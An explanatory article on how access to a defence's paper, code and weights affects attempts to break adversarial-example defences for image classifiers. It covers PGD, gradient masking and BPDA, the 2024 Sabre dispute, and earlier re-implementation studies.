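# How access to implementation details affects the evaluation of machine learning defences

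## What is a defence tested against, and what can the attacker know?

A machine learning defence is a method that keeps a model's output correct when someone deliberately manipulates the input. Researchers developed the methods for testing defences mainly on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Few defences come with a mathematical proof that they work, so researchers judge most of them by trying to break them. The outcome depends on the attacker's skill and on what the attacker has access to, which may be only the published paper or may also include the source code and the trained model.

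### Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that differs from an ordinary one by a small amount, within a stated bound, and that the model misclassifies. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and its true label $y$, it is any image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $j$ runs over the colour values that make up the image and $\varepsilon$ is the bound. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value in the picture by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

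Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took this bound from earlier work for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended image models. The earlier work had set it low enough that an image's true label should stay the same. The experiments in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still use it by default. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a bound, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that bounds of this type match real threats poorly. They argue that the bounds are still useful because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

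Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a defended model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack. In the comparison in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 bound has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about six points. For roughly one test image in four, the defended model is either wrong already or an attacker can make it wrong.

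Defences commonly take one of three forms:

- Robust training changes the model itself. In its main version, adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.
- Purification transforms the input before the classifier receives it, for instance by removing noise, in the hope of washing the manipulation out.
- Detection adds a test that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them. Some ordinary inputs will fail the test too, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report how the threshold for refusal affects clean accuracy.

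A robustly trained model is an ordinary network with unusual weights (the numbers set during training), so an attacker who has those weights has nearly everything needed to attack it. Purifiers and detectors add code around the network. That code involves implementation details, which are choices in the running system, such as preprocessing, rounding, thresholds and defaults, that a paper may omit.

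### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations search for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. The attacker starts from a random point within the bound and repeats one step many times:

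$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

- $x_i$ is the manipulated image after $i$ steps.
- $y$ is the true label of the original image.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the loss.
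- $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps the direction and discards the rate.
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $B$ is the set of all images within the bound around the original.
- $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any colour value that has strayed outside $B$ back to the nearest permitted one.

To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker needs both the code and the weights, because the calculation works backwards through every operation between the input and the output. Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient, but attackers have ways around that. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they fool the real one too.

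### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against attacks of increasing strength. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under an attack that takes a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with only the single-step attack would have made the network look about ten percentage points more robust than it did under twenty steps of PGD.

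Evaluators want to know the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under *every* permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. The measured share is therefore at least as high as the true one, apart from the sampling error of a finite test set.

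Certification approaches the true figure from the other side. A verifier proves, image by image, that no change within the bound alters the answer, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy, which gives

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

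The lower bound is often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained for certification. Most defences have only an upper bound, and how informative it is depends on the evaluator.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how much a defence's measured robustness can depend on the evaluator. It introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Three of the attacks follow gradients and one only sends queries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers, all of which had reported results against some attack. For all but one model, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and for one classifier of handwritten digits robust accuracy fell from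 a reported 64.25% to zero.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

One reason for such gaps is gradient masking, a property of a defence that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can arise by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it brings the model's probability for its chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow.

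Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. The model's clean accuracy was 81.30%, and a version of PGD with the usual loss reduced this only to 79.67%. With a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, robust accuracy fell to 41.16%. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they were not misled, but an evaluator who ran only the standard attack would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

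*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs of gradient masking. Two of them are that a looser bound fails to raise the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal) and that attacks without gradients beat attacks with them. The second sign appeared when Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. The best gradient-based attack left a robust accuracy of 32.34%, while the attack that only sends queries reduced it to 20.44%.

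An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs for the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one to be of very limited use, because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, and a new defence may stop those attacks for incidental reasons. AutoAttack is not adaptive in this sense and is meant as a minimum test.

An adaptive attack starts from a guess about why the defence stops ordinary attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe reading the defence's paper for possible weaknesses and studying its source code for more. They then usually wrote a new loss function. To attack a detector, for example, an attacker may want to include the detector's score in the loss, and it helps to know how the system computes that score and where the threshold lies. An attacker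 with less access can still guess, but the guesses are worse and there are fewer ways to check them.

### What the attacker may know

A defence paper should state a threat model, meaning its assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An evaluator breaks the defence by showing, within those assumptions, that its robustness is far below what the paper claims. If a defence claims robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, a successful attack that changes pixels by 20/255 may teach the evaluator something useful, but it does not break the defence.

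In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its entire design but not the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning, and it is why evaluations assume the attacker knows how the defence works.

The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

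Between an outsider and this fully informed attacker lie several levels of access.

| Level of access | What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The outputs of a running system, as probabilities or bare labels, perhaps with a cap on the number of queries | Estimate gradients from the outputs, or try a transfer attack |
| The paper | The published description | Plan an adaptive attack, and try it on a re-implementation (new code that someone other than the authors writes from the description) |
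| The paper and the code | The authors' program, without the trained model | Read the implementation details, then train a copy and attack that |
| The code and the trained weights | The model that the paper evaluated | Compute gradients on that model and attack it directly |
| Everything except secret keys and random draws | All settings and thresholds as well, and the distribution of any random numbers | Attack under the full assumption of an informed attacker |

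In a description-only evaluation, the evaluator has the paper but not the authors' code. The levels of access can't be strictly ranked, because a customer of a commercial service can send queries without seeing a paper, while a reviewer with the paper may have no running system to query.

The experiments by Mądry and colleagues give some idea of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Their network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against seven steps of PGD run on the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when they built the adversarial examples on a second copy, which had the same design and training but a different random initialisation. It was 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy, when the examples came from a substitute trained only on ordinary images. This is one network from 2017, and later transfer attacks may do better. The comparison also concerns an attacker who wants to fool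 one specific model. An evaluator who has the code but not the weights can train a copy and attack it with full gradients, which tests the method, though not the exact model behind the published numbers.

Authors usually describe the attacker's knowledge as black-box or white-box. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Tramèr and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the model's architecture, its weights and any other necessary information. Athalye and colleagues also include the defence itself, and exclude only the random numbers it draws at test time. Both definitions describe a hypothetical attacker, and authors can use either term without releasing anything. An evaluator may therefore have neither the weights nor the code for a defence whose paper claims white-box robustness.

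Athalye and colleagues re-implemented and examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, the re-implementation took five times as long as the security evaluation that followed. Croce and Hein used original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained from the authors' code, but several authors did not reply or could supply neither models nor code. Practice was improving by 2020, when source code was public or available on request for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

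## What does the code show that the paper leaves out?

A defence's code must specify every implementation choice, including any that the paper leaves out. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest treating the source code as the definitive reference for a defence. They note that specifying every detail in a paper is hard, especially within the eight pages that many conferences allow. They also argue that even the most careful evaluation can have subtle but fundamental flaws, and that other researchers are much more likely to run their own analysis if the code is released.

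The argument works best for the code that produced the published results, which is why Carlini and colleagues want authors to release the same code and model that they evaluated. But some of what a program does is accidental. For example, it may apply a faulty version of the filter that the paper describes. An evaluator needs both the program and the paper to notice the difference, because the program is evidence of what the authors tested and the paper is evidence of what they meant to test.

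### How paper and code come apart

A paper may leave out preprocessing because a line of code that rescales, compresses or rounds an image can seem like a minor detail. But rounding has no useful gradient, so a single rounding step before the classifier can stop projected gradient descent (PGD) from working.

Defaults decide what a defence does when nobody sets an option. Suppose that a purifier has an option to apply a random transformation to each image. With the option off, an attacker can run PGD as usual. With it on, a gradient that the attacker computes from one random draw is right for that draw only, and the system will make a different draw next time. The remedy that Athalye and colleagues use is called expectation over transformation, and it relies on the identity

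$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

where $t$ is a transformation that the system draws at random from the distribution $T$. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient for each and averages the results. To do this, the attacker has to know that the option was on and what $T$ was.

Thresholds cause a similar problem for detectors. A paper may plot detection rates across all thresholds without stating which one produced its main result. An evaluator who guesses wrong tests a different system from the published one, which will be easier to evade if the guessed threshold is too lax and harder if it is too strict.

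A single repository can also contain two versions of a defence. Carlini and colleagues observe that developers care most about running their evaluation efficiently, while a newcomer needs a simple and correct way to run the whole defence on one input. If the developers write separate code for each purpose, the two versions may behave differently.

Bugs can occur in the defence or in the attack code that tests it, and a bug in the attack can make the defence look stronger or weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the attack Zhang and colleagues ran in 2024 on a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan let changes to the input grow to as much as 160/255, twenty times the standard bound of 8/255. Within the standard bound, the defence kept some robustness. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true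 robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the bound, and a reader can check that only by examining the attack code or its outputs.

Authors can keep changing the code after the paper is final. The repository then contains a defence that no reviewer has read about, and an evaluator who downloads it may be testing something other than the published method.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

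Attackers can get past a step that has no useful gradient if they know it is there. The usual technique is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their study of nine ICLR 2018 defences.

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a system. The forward pass runs the system on an input and records the result of each operation. The backward pass goes through the operations in reverse order and multiplies their derivatives together, so a single step with a derivative of zero can make the whole gradient zero. In BPDA, the attacker uses the true step on the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass.

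Take a system with two input values, $a$ and $b$. It rounds each to one decimal and then computes the score $3a - 4b$. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.62, 0.38) rounds to (0.6, 0.4) and scores

$$3 \times 0.6 - 4 \times 0.4 = 0.2,$$

so the system assigns it to class A. Suppose that the attacker may move each value by up to 0.08.

Raising $a$ from 0.62 to 0.63 doesn't change the score, because the system still rounds it to 0.6. The score jumps only where a value crosses a rounding boundary, such as 0.65. The true gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent stays where it started.

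On the backward pass, BPDA treats rounding as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The gradient of the score is then (3, −4), so the attacker should lower $a$ and raise $b$. PGD moves both values by the same amount and, with a step size of 0.02, reaches the edge of the bound in four steps.

| Steps taken | Input | After rounding | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
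| 0 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | A |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | A |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | A |
| 4 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | B |

The score doesn't move during the first three steps. The attack keeps going because the substitute gradient still points in the right direction.

The attacker also needs the true rounding step on the forward pass. An attacker who drops the rounding on both passes and stops as soon as the score turns negative might stop at (0.57, 0.43), where the unrounded score is $3 \times 0.57 - 4 \times 0.43 = -0.01$. The real system rounds this input back to (0.6, 0.4) and still answers class A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. An attacker who builds a copy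 from a paper that never mentions the rounding has the same problem, perhaps without knowing it.

The identity function is a natural substitute for many purifiers, because a purifier is supposed to return an image close to the one it received. If $g$ is the purifier, $f$ the classifier and $\hat{x}$ the current image, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

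The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses it as if it were the gradient at the original. For a step that changes its input more drastically, the attacker has to find a smooth function that approximates it.

BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients because each iteration uses an approximate gradient. An attacker can also apply BPDA to a part of the defence that already has a gradient, which helps when the exact gradient is uninformative. When the exact gradient is good, replacing it with an approximation can weaken the attack.

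### What Sabre claimed

A 2024 dispute about a defence called Sabre centred on misuse of BPDA. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented the defence in *Sabre*, a paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Sabre is a purifier that filters an image by its frequencies (adaptive spectral filtering) and rebuilds it (input reconstruction) before classification.

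Some of the published results could not have been correct. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the paper reported an accuracy of more than 60% against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains why no classifier can do better than about 10%. The attacker can turn any image plain grey by setting every pixel to 0.5. The classifier can give only one answer for that grey image, and with ten digits that answer is right about one time in ten.

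In another result, the defended model scored 83% on ordinary inputs and 94% under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence had removed noise from the inputs and so increased accuracy. Carlini answered that an attack that returns the image unchanged would then be stronger than the attacks in their evaluation, because it would leave accuracy at 83%.

He found a similar error in a defence from the previous year's conference. Its paper reported an attack success rate of only about 30% for changes of up to 2.5 per pixel, although changes of up to 1.0 are enough to turn any image into any other.

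Readers could tell without the code that these evaluations contained mistakes, but they could not tell from the figures where the mistake in Sabre's evaluation was. The attack might have been badly tuned, the program might have contained a bug, or the system might have included a step missing from the paper.

### Three releases of the code

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's technical paper on the case, traces the problem to a bug in the evaluation code. The first release wrapped Sabre's entire input transformation in BPDA, so the attack followed a substitute gradient even though the transformation had its own usable gradient. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

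Diallo and Patras responded that this first release was incomplete and published a new version. Carlini accepted that code may have bugs, especially after researchers clean it up for release. But he objected that the new version, as well as correcting mistakes, added components to the defence that the paper had never described. The second break exploited one of them, a step that rounds the input.

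The line that sets this rounding appears in the code change that Carlini printed. If $\varepsilon$ is the attack bound in the defence's settings, the number of decimals that the system keeps is

$$d = \max\Big(0,\; \min\big(1,\; -\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon) \rfloor - 1\big)\Big).$$

With the usual MNIST bound of 0.3, $d$ is 0 and the system turns every pixel black or white. With the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, $d$ is 1 and the system rounds to one decimal, as in the example above.

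These two settings have very different effects. On handwritten digits, most pixels are already close to black or white. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, the rounding turns it black again and removes the manipulation.

On colour photographs the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and the attacker can move each colour value by about 0.03. If the values are spread evenly, about 63% lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the attacker to push them across. Each value pushed across changes by a full 0.1 after rounding, about three times the attacker's limit. Rounding to one decimal therefore removes little of the manipulation and can even enlarge it, although it hides the gradient. The rule also assumes that the defender knows how large a change the attacker will make, which an evaluator would want to know.

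Carlini broke the second release with another one-line change, this time adding a missing BPDA wrapper around the rounding. The rounding function's name in the code suggests that it was meant to be differentiable, but its gradient was evidently no use to the attack.

According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras defended leaving the new components out of the paper by saying that these details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. He replied that this contradicted their answer to the first break. He argued that if the new components are unnecessary, their absence does not excuse the first release's failure, and if they are necessary, the paper should have described them.

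The disagreement may partly be about what "fundamental" means. Rounding may be marginal to the idea of filtering an image by its frequencies but still essential to the system's robust accuracy. To someone checking a robustness figure, whatever produces the figure matters, even if it is uninteresting as an idea.

The authors responded to the second break by saying that the fix was incomplete and needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times over six weeks to ask for the code or a description of the change, and then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success. He published his account on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference.

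The third release, around 27 May, changed about 300 lines of the repository, and Carlini found that these changes were not documented in the paper either. One line discretised the inputs, rounding each value to the nearest of a limited set of levels. Carlini broke this release by commenting that line out while generating the adversarial examples.

This method is cruder than BPDA because it drops the awkward step from both the forward and backward passes. It can still work if the attacker continues past the first apparent success. In the two-value example, an attacker who ignores the rounding but continues to the edge of the bound also reaches (0.54, 0.46), which the real system assigns to class B.

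Carlini revised his paper on 27 May and again on 1 July 2024. He was a party to this dispute, and the account of the correspondence is mostly his. The breaks depend much less on his word, because he printed the first two code changes in full and anyone with the same versions of the repository can repeat them. The two sides also seem to agree about what the defence paper omitted, since its authors argued that the missing components did not need to be included.

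### Would a re-implementation have failed too?

An evaluator with only the paper could have re-implemented the spectral filtering and the reconstruction, but would have left out the rounding and the misplaced BPDA wrapper. With the wrapper removed, Sabre's first release had a robust accuracy of 0%. This modified release is close to what the evaluator would have built because, according to Carlini, the undocumented components were added only in the second release. An attack with ordinary gradients would therefore probably have broken the re-implementation too.

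An attack that broke someone else's copy of the defence would have been easier to dismiss. Diallo and Patras answered the first break by saying that the code was incomplete, and they could have said the same about a copy with more justification. The evaluator would have had no way to test the missing step. Carlini could test it because he had the new code to attack each time they added something.

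The re-implementation also could not have explained the published figures. The evaluator would have measured a robust accuracy near zero on the re-implementation and read a much higher figure for the original system. The gap could have come from a weak attack, an unreported step, a bug in the original code or an error in the re-implementation. The wrapper in the first release is a specific cause that other researchers can check by running the same attack with and without it.

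Even with the code, we cannot tell which bug inflated the figures. If the first release really was incomplete, Diallo and Patras may have run their published experiments on a version that included the rounding. The inflated figures would then have come from the missing wrapper around the rounding as well as the unnecessary wrapper around the whole transformation. The grey-image argument shows that the evaluation was wrong in either case, but an evaluator would need the code as it stood at the time of the experiments to identify the cause.

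## What does a break built from the paper alone establish?

Between 2016 and 2018, evaluators often had to re-implement a defence before attacking it because its code had not been released. Their studies show how to check a re-implementation and what that check does not establish.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation in 2016 as a way to make any ordinary neural network robust by changing how it is trained. A classifier turns its raw class scores $z_i$ into probabilities with a function called softmax:

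$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. In defensive distillation, the developer trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets $T$ back to 1 when that network goes into use. On MNIST, an attack that alters a few pixels succeeded 97% of the time without this defence and 0.45% of the time with it.

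Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, re-implemented the defence and the attack. They used the same nine-layer design with a slightly smaller learning rate, and their distilled network had a clean accuracy of 99.1%. A modified version of the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images while changing an average of about 36 pixels, less than 5% of the picture. Each attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer, so the network's robust accuracy was at most 3.6%.

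The defence had worked because very large output scores masked the gradient. During training, the scores are divided by a temperature $T$ of 100 before the softmax, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the scores by $T$ before computing it. This explanation follows from the published training recipe, so it should hold for any network trained that way, including the original.

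They also learned from Papernot and colleagues that the attack used in the defence paper differed slightly from the published description. The published version computed gradients from the raw scores, but Papernot and colleagues had used the probabilities when they attacked distilled networks. Without this private exchange, an evaluator would have rebuilt the wrong attack, although the difference did not affect the break, because both versions fail on a distilled network, for separate reasons.

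A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported a fuller re-implementation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They copied the original architecture and training settings and obtained a clean accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, the same as in the defence paper. On its own, matching clean accuracy shows that the network trained properly but not that the defence is active, since an undistilled MNIST network scores about as well as a distilled one.

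Running the older attack on the re-implemented network is a better check. As Carlini and Wagner raised the temperature, the older attack's success rate fell rapidly, just as the defence paper had reported. The re-implementation therefore had the property that made the defence look good. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image at a temperature of 100.

Those attacks had no fixed bound. They searched for the smallest change that would produce the chosen wrong answer, and success alone means little when the attacker may change the image as much as necessary. The more informative figure is the average size of the change, here measured as

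$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2}$$

with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was 0.33 for an undefended network and 0.60 for a distilled one, and on MNIST it rose from 1.76 to 2.2. Distillation did make the attacker's changes larger, but on MNIST the temperature had no visible effect on the distance. Carlini and Wagner also built adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network, and when they made the wrong answer confident enough, all of them fooled the distilled network too. This second break uses no gradient from the defence.

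### Attacks that carry over from one copy to another

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They re-implemented seven of the ten because no code was available, even after they had asked the authors. They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
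- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which method the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the same training data.

For several detectors, the study first confirmed that its re-implementation caught the weak attacks used in the original paper. Two detectors trained on adversarial examples, one by Grosse and colleagues and one by Gong and colleagues, caught nearly all of these attacks. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99%. A method by Feinman and colleagues runs the network many times with random units switched off (dropout) and flags an image if the answers vary. It caught 96% of the attacks while flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary images.

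The table gives results for four of the ten detectors against a stronger attack. In the perfect-knowledge column, the figure in brackets is the average distance for an undefended network.

| Detector | Zero knowledge: attacks flagged | Perfect knowledge: average distance | Limited knowledge: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples (Grosse) | 98.5% | 2.26 (2.05) | 98% |
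| Inner layers (Metzen) | 81%, along with 28% of ordinary images | 0.227 (0.169) | 84%, or 98% with changes 28% larger |
| Density of inner-layer outputs (Feinman) | Effective on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 (2.05) | Succeeds at the same distance as with perfect knowledge |
| Dropout (Feinman) | 75% | 3.68 (2.05) | 90%, or 98% with changes 15% larger |

The numbers are for MNIST, except the first two entries on Metzen's detector, which are for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker with perfect knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They considered dropout the only one not completely broken, although the changes that fooled it on CIFAR-10 were still invisible.

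Some re-implementations were a weaker basis for judgement than others. Metzen's detector was very hard to train, and the 81% comes from the best version that Carlini and Wagner could produce. Metzen and colleagues might have trained a better one. Li and colleagues had tested another detector on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but Carlini and Wagner attacked it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They argue that ImageNet classifiers are easier to attack, which is plausible, but they did not test the published system.

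In their limited-knowledge experiments, Carlini and Wagner tested whether a break of one copy of a defence carries over to another. They usually split the training data in half, trained a copy on each half, built adversarial examples on one copy and tried them on the other. Success rates of 90% or more suggest that a break seldom depends on the exact weights or training images. But both copies came from the same program, so the experiments don't show whether a break survives a difference in the code, such as a rounding step that only one side knows about.

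MagNet, a defence by Meng and Chen, is designed for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the weights of the defence's own networks. Those small networks are trained to reconstruct ordinary pictures, and MagNet uses them to detect some manipulated images and purify the rest. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained new models with Meng and Chen's code, which lacked the CIFAR-10 version, so they implemented that version from the paper. To attack the defence, they trained 32 reconstruction networks of their own and searched for images that fooled all of them together. These images then fooled the defender's separate networks 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Their average distance from the original images rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

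The evaluators could not obtain any code for "Efficient Defenses", by Zantedeschi and colleagues, so they re-implemented the defence from its description. An existing attack succeeded every time without modification, with perturbations about 26% larger than for an undefended network on MNIST and 20% larger on CIFAR-10. The paper on the break does not report the re-implementation's clean accuracy or compare it with the original results, so the case for its fidelity depends on the method being simple. The defence adds random noise of a stated strength to the training images and caps the output of each unit at 1, so there are few steps the description could have left out. The same lack of checks would be a serious weakness in a break of a purifier with many parts.

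### Where the copy and the original differ

Athalye and colleagues' study of nine ICLR 2018 defences allows a rough comparison of defences with and without public code. Four of the nine had complete code available when the study was written. The table compares the result each defence's paper reported under attack with the accuracy left after the new attacks. The datasets and bounds vary by row.

| Defence | Complete code | Accuracy in the defence paper | Accuracy after the new attack |
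|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | Yes | About 46% | 47% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | Yes | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | Yes | 32.8% | 0% |
| Detection by local dimensionality (Ma) | Yes | Adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (Buckman) | No | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon) | No | Single-step attack only | 0% |
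| PixelDefend (Song) | No | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei) | No | Over 95% for the strongest model | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na) | No | 16% | 15% |

Attacks broke three of the four defences with complete code and four of the five without it, though one of those four only partly. Nine cases are too few to measure how code affects the outcome, but nothing in them suggests that missing code protected a defence or that the breaks depended on having the code.

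The best evidence that a re-implementation is faithful comes from thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a string of zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues ran the original paper's attack on an adversarially trained version and reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy. BPDA then reduced the same model's accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The drop is hard to blame on the re-implementation, which matched the published result until the attack changed.

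The evaluators' copy of PixelDefend was less exact. The defence purifies an image by moving it towards images to which a generative model assigns high probability. The paper used a PixelCNN, but the evaluators used the related PixelCNN++ because a trained version was available. Robust accuracy fell to 9%, compared with the 46% claimed in the paper. The substitution probably made little difference, since BPDA treats the purifier as a black box on the backward pass, but the original model might have been somewhat harder to attack.

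An attack that breaks the idea behind a defence can fail against the system that implements it, as happened with Defense-GAN. This defence uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures of digits, and replaces each input with the closest picture the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues reasoned that a perfect version would leave the generator's own pictures unchanged, so they searched those pictures for adversarial examples. They found them every time, at 1.46 times the distance for an undefended classifier.

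The attack failed on the real defence. Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the closest picture its generator can produce, but doesn't find it exactly. The system therefore shifts even the generator's own pictures slightly, which often removes the manipulation. A second attack, built with BPDA against the actual procedure, reduced accuracy only to 55%. An evaluator who had rebuilt Defense-GAN from its stated principle, with an ideal search, would have reported a robust accuracy of zero.

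### How often a re-implementation fails

Outside the literature on attacks, Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, measured how often a skilled reader can rebuild a method from its paper. He tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers published between 1984 and 2017, excluding any whose code he had seen before he succeeded. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, allowing for small numerical differences. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

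Raff did not record why each attempt failed. From memory, he lists ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive, and settings that seemed minor but greatly changed the results. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. Papers were easier to reproduce when they stated their settings, but releasing code made no significant difference to whether he could reproduce a paper without using it.

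Help from authors mattered much more. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 where he got a reply and only 1 of the 24 where he did not. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify machine learning results, describes this as reproducibility rising to 85% when authors help. The 85% is best compared with the 4% for papers where he got no reply, not with the overall 63.5%, because Raff presumably wrote mostly about papers that were giving him trouble. He also points out that a reply may have made him try harder.

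The evaluators who broke defences between 2016 and 2018 had some of this help. Carlini and Wagner thank Papernot for discussing his implementation of distillation, and the detector study thanks four researchers whose defences it examined. An evaluator who has only the paper's description and can't reach its authors is in a worse position than these evaluators were.

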